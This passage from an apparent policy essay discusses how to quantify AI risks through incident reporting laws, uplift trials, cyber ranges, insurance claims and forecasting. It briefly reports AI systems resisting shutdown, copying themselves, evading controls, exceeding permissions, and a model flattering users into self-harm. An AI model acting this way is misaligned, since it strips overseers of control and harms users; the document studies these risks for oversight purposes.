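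Backup network: $50 million ÷ $4 billion = 1.25% a year
Manual processing: $40 million ÷ $1 billion = 4% a year

The backup network is worth buying once the annual chance of a failure exceeds 1.25%, and the training only above 4%. The network is the better purchase at any probability high enough to justify either, and a more frightening scenario would change that only if it changed how much each measure saves. A regulator could also use the loss range to decide how much insurance a developer must carry, though the insurer would still need a probability to set the premium.

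## Evidence that would allow more risks to be quantified

An insurer asked to cover a developer's losses could set a premium with more confidence if it knew how often AI agents overstep their limits, how many criminals use AI and how often their attacks succeed. Much of this evidence exists or could feasibly be collected, but it is split among several organisations, and some have reasons to keep it private.

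| Evidence | Input it would improve | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports with the number of opportunities | Rate of precursor events | AI developers and the authorities they report to |
| Trials with current models | Uplift | Research groups and developers |
| Realistic cyber test ranges | Chance that an attack succeeds | Government institutes, developers, security companies |
| Insurance claims | Base rate and loss per attack | Insurers |
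| Threat intelligence | Actor count and attempts | AI developers, security companies, intelligence agencies |
| Access for outside evaluators | Success rates that now rest on a developer's word | AI developers |

### Incident reports with the number of opportunities

Lawmakers have made most progress on incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with 13 authors, describes California's SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, because acting too early can entrench bad rules and waiting can leave people exposed. But a count of incidents isn't yet a rate. Suppose companies report 12 break-ins by AI agents in one year and 24 in the next, while the number of agent runs grows from 10 million to 40 million:

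First year: 12 ÷ 10 million = 1.2 per million runs
Second year: 24 ÷ 40 million = 0.6 per million runs

The number of incidents can double while the rate per run halves, if the number of runs quadruples. Calculating a rate therefore requires the number of runs, which New York's RAISE Act will not require developers to report. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's form must ask for the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company could answer all of these truthfully without giving analysts enough information to calculate a rate. The duty starts on 1 January 2027, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according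 to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

California already requires incident reports within 15 days, but only for serious cases. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the threshold as deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Precursor analysis depends on near misses, many of which fall below this threshold. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Governor Newsom asked state agencies in September how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents", and on 18 November he published recommendations that include wider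 reporting, though these are still proposals.

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Reports should also include patterns from monitoring that may be connected to the incident, including data on near misses. This is the closest any of the three regimes comes to a denominator, but companies only have to supply it after a serious incident.

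Outsiders will see little of this, because both states exempt incident reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised, aggregated summaries. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that California's summary won't show which models were involved, so readers won't be able to tell whether newer models cause fewer incidents than older ones. Either state could publish the number of runs and the model's generation without naming the company, although with so few frontier developers, some readers would guess which one was involved.

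Companies may also avoid reporting minor events because they fear the consequences. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' 2026 workshop suggested copying NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. They also wanted legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before fixing it.

### Larger trials with current models

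Trials measure uplift, which most models of misuse otherwise take from expert opinion. The biology trial of 2025 found no clear effect on its main endpoint, partly because so few people finished. Suppose 5% of novices succeed using the internet alone, and a developer wants to know whether a new model raises this to 15%. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is then:

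n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 140

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. The middle term measures how much the two groups' results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the gap. The trial needs about 280 people. The biology trial had 153, which would have given it only slightly better than even odds of detecting this rise.

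| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 40% | 70 |
| 20% | 40% | 78 |
| 5% | 15% | 137 |
| 5% | 10% | 431 |

The first row uses the success rates the biology trial's organisers expected, and their trial was about the right size for those rates. The second row uses Righetti's assumption about PhDs, who account for most of the baseline risk in that model and whom nobody has tested this way. A trial with 160 PhDs would be harder to recruit for but could settle a more important input to the model.

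Researchers could also get more information from each participant by registering progress through the steps as the main endpoint, since most people complete some steps even if they never finish. They would then have to judge how much partial progress helps an attacker.

Trial results also go out of date quickly. A permanent laboratory that recruited continuously could add a group of participants for each major new model and publish results within months. It would need a new comparison group each time, because people get better at using AI and ordinary internet searches increasingly return AI-written answers. Casper and Mindermann compare such studies to drug trials, which start small and controlled before moving closer to real conditions. They report that some AI companies already test whether their models help people plan biological attacks.

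### Cyber ranges and outside evaluators

A cyber range is a simulated network on which testers can let an AI agent attack without harming anyone. Its main advantage for a risk model is that the same agent attempts the whole attack, so nobody has to assume that the steps are independent. In a hypothetical test with 100 runs, 40 agents get into the network, 30 of those take over an administrator's account, and 24 of those copy the data:

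Getting in: 40 ÷ 100 = 40%
Taking over the account: 30 ÷ 40 = 75%
Copying the data: 24 ÷ 30 = 80%
Whole attack: 24%

Participants in the 2026 workshop saw the UK AISI's ranges as a move in the right direction. They considered ordinary benchmarks useful mainly for showing that a capability exists. But a range with nobody defending it measures success against an inattentive victim, while real attacks can last weeks as both sides adapt. Suppose the success rate falls from 24% to 6% when a security team responds, and 70% of companies have such a team:

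0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 6% = 11.4%

The 70% has to come from outside the range. Insurers are a likely source, because they can ask companies about their security before covering them.

Developers run many of these tests themselves and decide what to publish. Outside evaluators can check the results if they have enough access. Casper and Mindermann note that the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower limit on the worst the model could do. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed that GPT-4o had become so flattering that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Evaluators can get closer to the worst case if they can use a version that doesn't refuse requests and connect it to tools. Ideally, they would do this on infrastructure that prevents them from copying the model and the developer from seeing their tests. Hiding the tests makes the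 measurements more reliable, because a developer that knows the questions can train the model on them. Casper and Mindermann consider secure infrastructure feasible but say that practice lags behind.

California recently passed two laws, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a registry of AI auditors. The November proposals would go further by requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Illinois will require independent compliance audits from 2027, and New York has opened a $55 million centre at Binghamton to evaluate advanced systems. An audit showing that a company followed its own safety framework wouldn't provide a probability, so evaluators need a mandate to measure success rates.

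The workshop's participants warned against letting one organisation advise a developer and later audit it. Randomly assigning evaluators to developers would make it harder for a company to pick a lenient evaluator, and the paper lists this as an idea for further research.

### Insurance claims and threat intelligence

Insurers can calculate claim rates because they routinely count both policyholders and claims. If 40 of an insurer's 8,000 business customers claim for ransomware in a year, the rate is 0.5%. The insurer also knows what each claim cost, at least up to the policy limit. These records omit uninsured companies and losses too small to claim.

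The records are less useful for estimating marginal risk unless someone notes whether the attacker used AI. Jackson and colleagues report that websites tracking software vulnerabilities typically leave this out, even when other sources confirm that AI was used. Insurers could ask their investigators to mark each claim as "AI use confirmed", "suspected" or "no evidence found". The last category would include attackers who hid their use of AI, so the confirmed share would be a minimum estimate of AI use.

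Estimates of harm also vary so much between sources that, according to workshop participants, it is hard to test a model against past losses, even where records exist. Suppose one source puts last year's ransomware losses at $2 billion and another at $10 billion. A model that estimates $5 billion is then two and a half times the first figure but half the second. Changes in losses are easier to compare than totals. If the first source rises to $2.4 billion the next year and the second to $12 billion, both show a 20% increase. An analyst should therefore follow each source separately and check that what it counts hasn't changed, because a new reporting requirement can raise recorded losses even when actual losses haven't risen.

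As attackers adopt AI unseen, analysts lose their baseline of attacks made without it, and this problem is harder to fix. Analysts can preserve records from before 2023, but these reflect the defences of that time as well as the attackers, so new comparisons may have to come from trials with recruited participants, as the workshop paper suggests.

AI companies hold some of the missing evidence on attackers, because they can see accounts that misuse their models. One company's count is incomplete, but two companies could estimate the total with a method that biologists use for fish in a lake. Suppose one company identifies 60 criminal groups among its users, the other identifies 40, and a neutral body that compares the lists finds 12 groups on both. The second company found 12 of the first company's 60, or 20%, so its 40 groups are probably about 20% of the total:

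60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200 groups

The method assumes that every group is equally likely to be caught and that being caught by one company doesn't change its chance of being caught by the other. The most skilled groups may evade both, which would make the estimate of 200 too low. Groups using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, may appear on neither list. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models trail the frontier by only 3 to 12 months.

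Sharing such lists requires an organisation that competitors trust. Jackson and colleagues recommend a centre for exchanging information about AI threats, with the level of detail depending on the recipient. The public might learn how a risk model is built, while a trusted technical body sees the sensitive values. Companies could also use the shared data to check the assumptions in their risk models. For example, an estimate that assumes only experts attempt a certain attack is out of date once beginners start trying it.

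### Testing models against later events

An estimate can be wrong even with better inputs, so someone has to compare it with what happens. A cyber model that predicts a tenfold rise in losses is easy to test. If there were 40 major attacks last year, chance alone would typically move the count to between about 28 and 52, while a tenfold rise would bring it to 400. A predicted rise of 20% is much harder to check. Even if attacks are independent, there must be about 430 a year for a rise of that size to have an 80% chance of being distinguishable from chance variation.

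A failed prediction can also have several causes. Suppose the model expected five times as many attempts and twice the success rate, which gives the tenfold rise. Attempts do rise fivefold, but companies improve their defences and the success rate halves:

Predicted: 5 × 2 = 10 times the losses
Observed: 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 times the losses

The modellers can learn that they were right about the attackers and wrong about the defenders only if they publish separate predictions for each in advance, along with the data source and the date on which they will check them.

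Before any outcome is known, modellers can check whether their conclusions are stable. They can vary each input to see how much the result changes, or ask several groups of experts to supply the inputs and see whether the same ones affect the result most. Jackson and colleagues consider such checks a partial substitute for outcomes. A model can pass them and still be wrong, but they show which inputs most need better evidence.

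Analysts can score the forecasters who supply those inputs on questions that will be settled soon, such as how many incidents California will report next year. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If every event has a true probability of 30%, a forecaster who always says 30% has roughly a 95% chance of a better score than one who always says 50% after about 60 independent questions. That is a manageable number, unlike the hundred thousand or more needed for one-in-a-million events. In practice it would take more than 60, because a single breakthrough can settle many questions about AI at once, so the questions aren't fully independent.

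A good score on such questions is a reason to trust a forecaster's predictions of next year's trial results, but a much weaker reason to trust their estimate of the probability of extinction. Workshop participants also disagreed about whether generalist forecasters can judge technical questions, such as how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack. Some wanted to use AI systems as simulated experts, since few people understand both the subject and AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is circular to ask AI systems to estimate the danger of systems like themselves. Scoring the AI systems' forecasts in the same way would at least expose poor judgement on near-term questions.

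Two teams can also model the same risk without seeing each other's work. Suppose both assume 200 criminal groups and a loss of $5 million per successful attack:

Team A: 200 × 5 attempts × 2% × $5 million = $100 million a year
Team B: 200 × 20 attempts × 4% × $5 million = $800 million a year

The teams' estimates differ eightfold because they disagree fourfold about attempts and twofold about success, so they should look for evidence on attempts first. Agreement between the teams would have been weaker evidence than it seemed if both had relied on the same experts.

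Weather forecasters combine their models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well, and they use each day's weather to update the weights. Jackson and colleagues favour a similar approach for AI, but for catastrophes there are no outcomes from which to calculate the weights. Cybersecurity modellers can also compare their models more easily because they share a standard list of attack steps called MITRE ATT&CK. No equivalent exists for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control, so models of those risks are harder to compare.

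### What would have to be discovered about loss of control

Casper and Mindermann call the assessment of loss of control "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Researchers have measured some of the abilities an AI would need to escape human control, including copying itself to other computers and resisting shutdown. They have also seen agents earn money in cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. Casper and Mindermann treat these measurements as evidence about each ability separately and say that AI systems can't yet cause a full loss of control.

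A tested theory linking training to behaviour would help researchers quantify more risks. The physicists who ruled out igniting the atmosphere could rely on laws already tested in laboratories. AI researchers would need something comparable, such as a formula that uses a description of a model's training to predict how often it will break its limits when it believes nobody is watching. They could test the formula by training 20 models in different ways, publishing the predictions and then measuring the models' behaviour. The theory would also have to work for models more capable than those used to develop it, and researchers would need a way to tell whether a model recognised the test.

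The other discovery would be that small failures predict larger ones. Suppose developers record 1,000 cases in which an agent exceeds its permissions. In 50 of them it reaches an outside system, and in two of those 50 it keeps operating for more than a day while people try to stop it. If these proportions, 5% and 4%, held across several generations of models, 3,000 minor cases would predict about six of the most serious kind, and anyone could check that prediction. Estimating the risk of a permanent loss of control would also require knowing how often people would never regain control in such cases. There would be no observed cases to estimate that from, and a more capable model might change all the proportions at once. The counts would still give regulators an early warning if serious cases began to grow faster than minor ones.

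### Where more data would not be enough

Better intelligence can show what a government is able to do and sometimes what it plans, but more years of records wouldn't provide a stable rate at which it decides to attack.

Data on gradual harms can give early warning even if they don't support an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Casper and Mindermann cite a study of a ChatGPT discussion forum, where talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before journalists reported it. Similar monitoring could show whether people are handing more decisions to AI or trusting the news less. People would still disagree about which of those changes are harmful, because they have different values.
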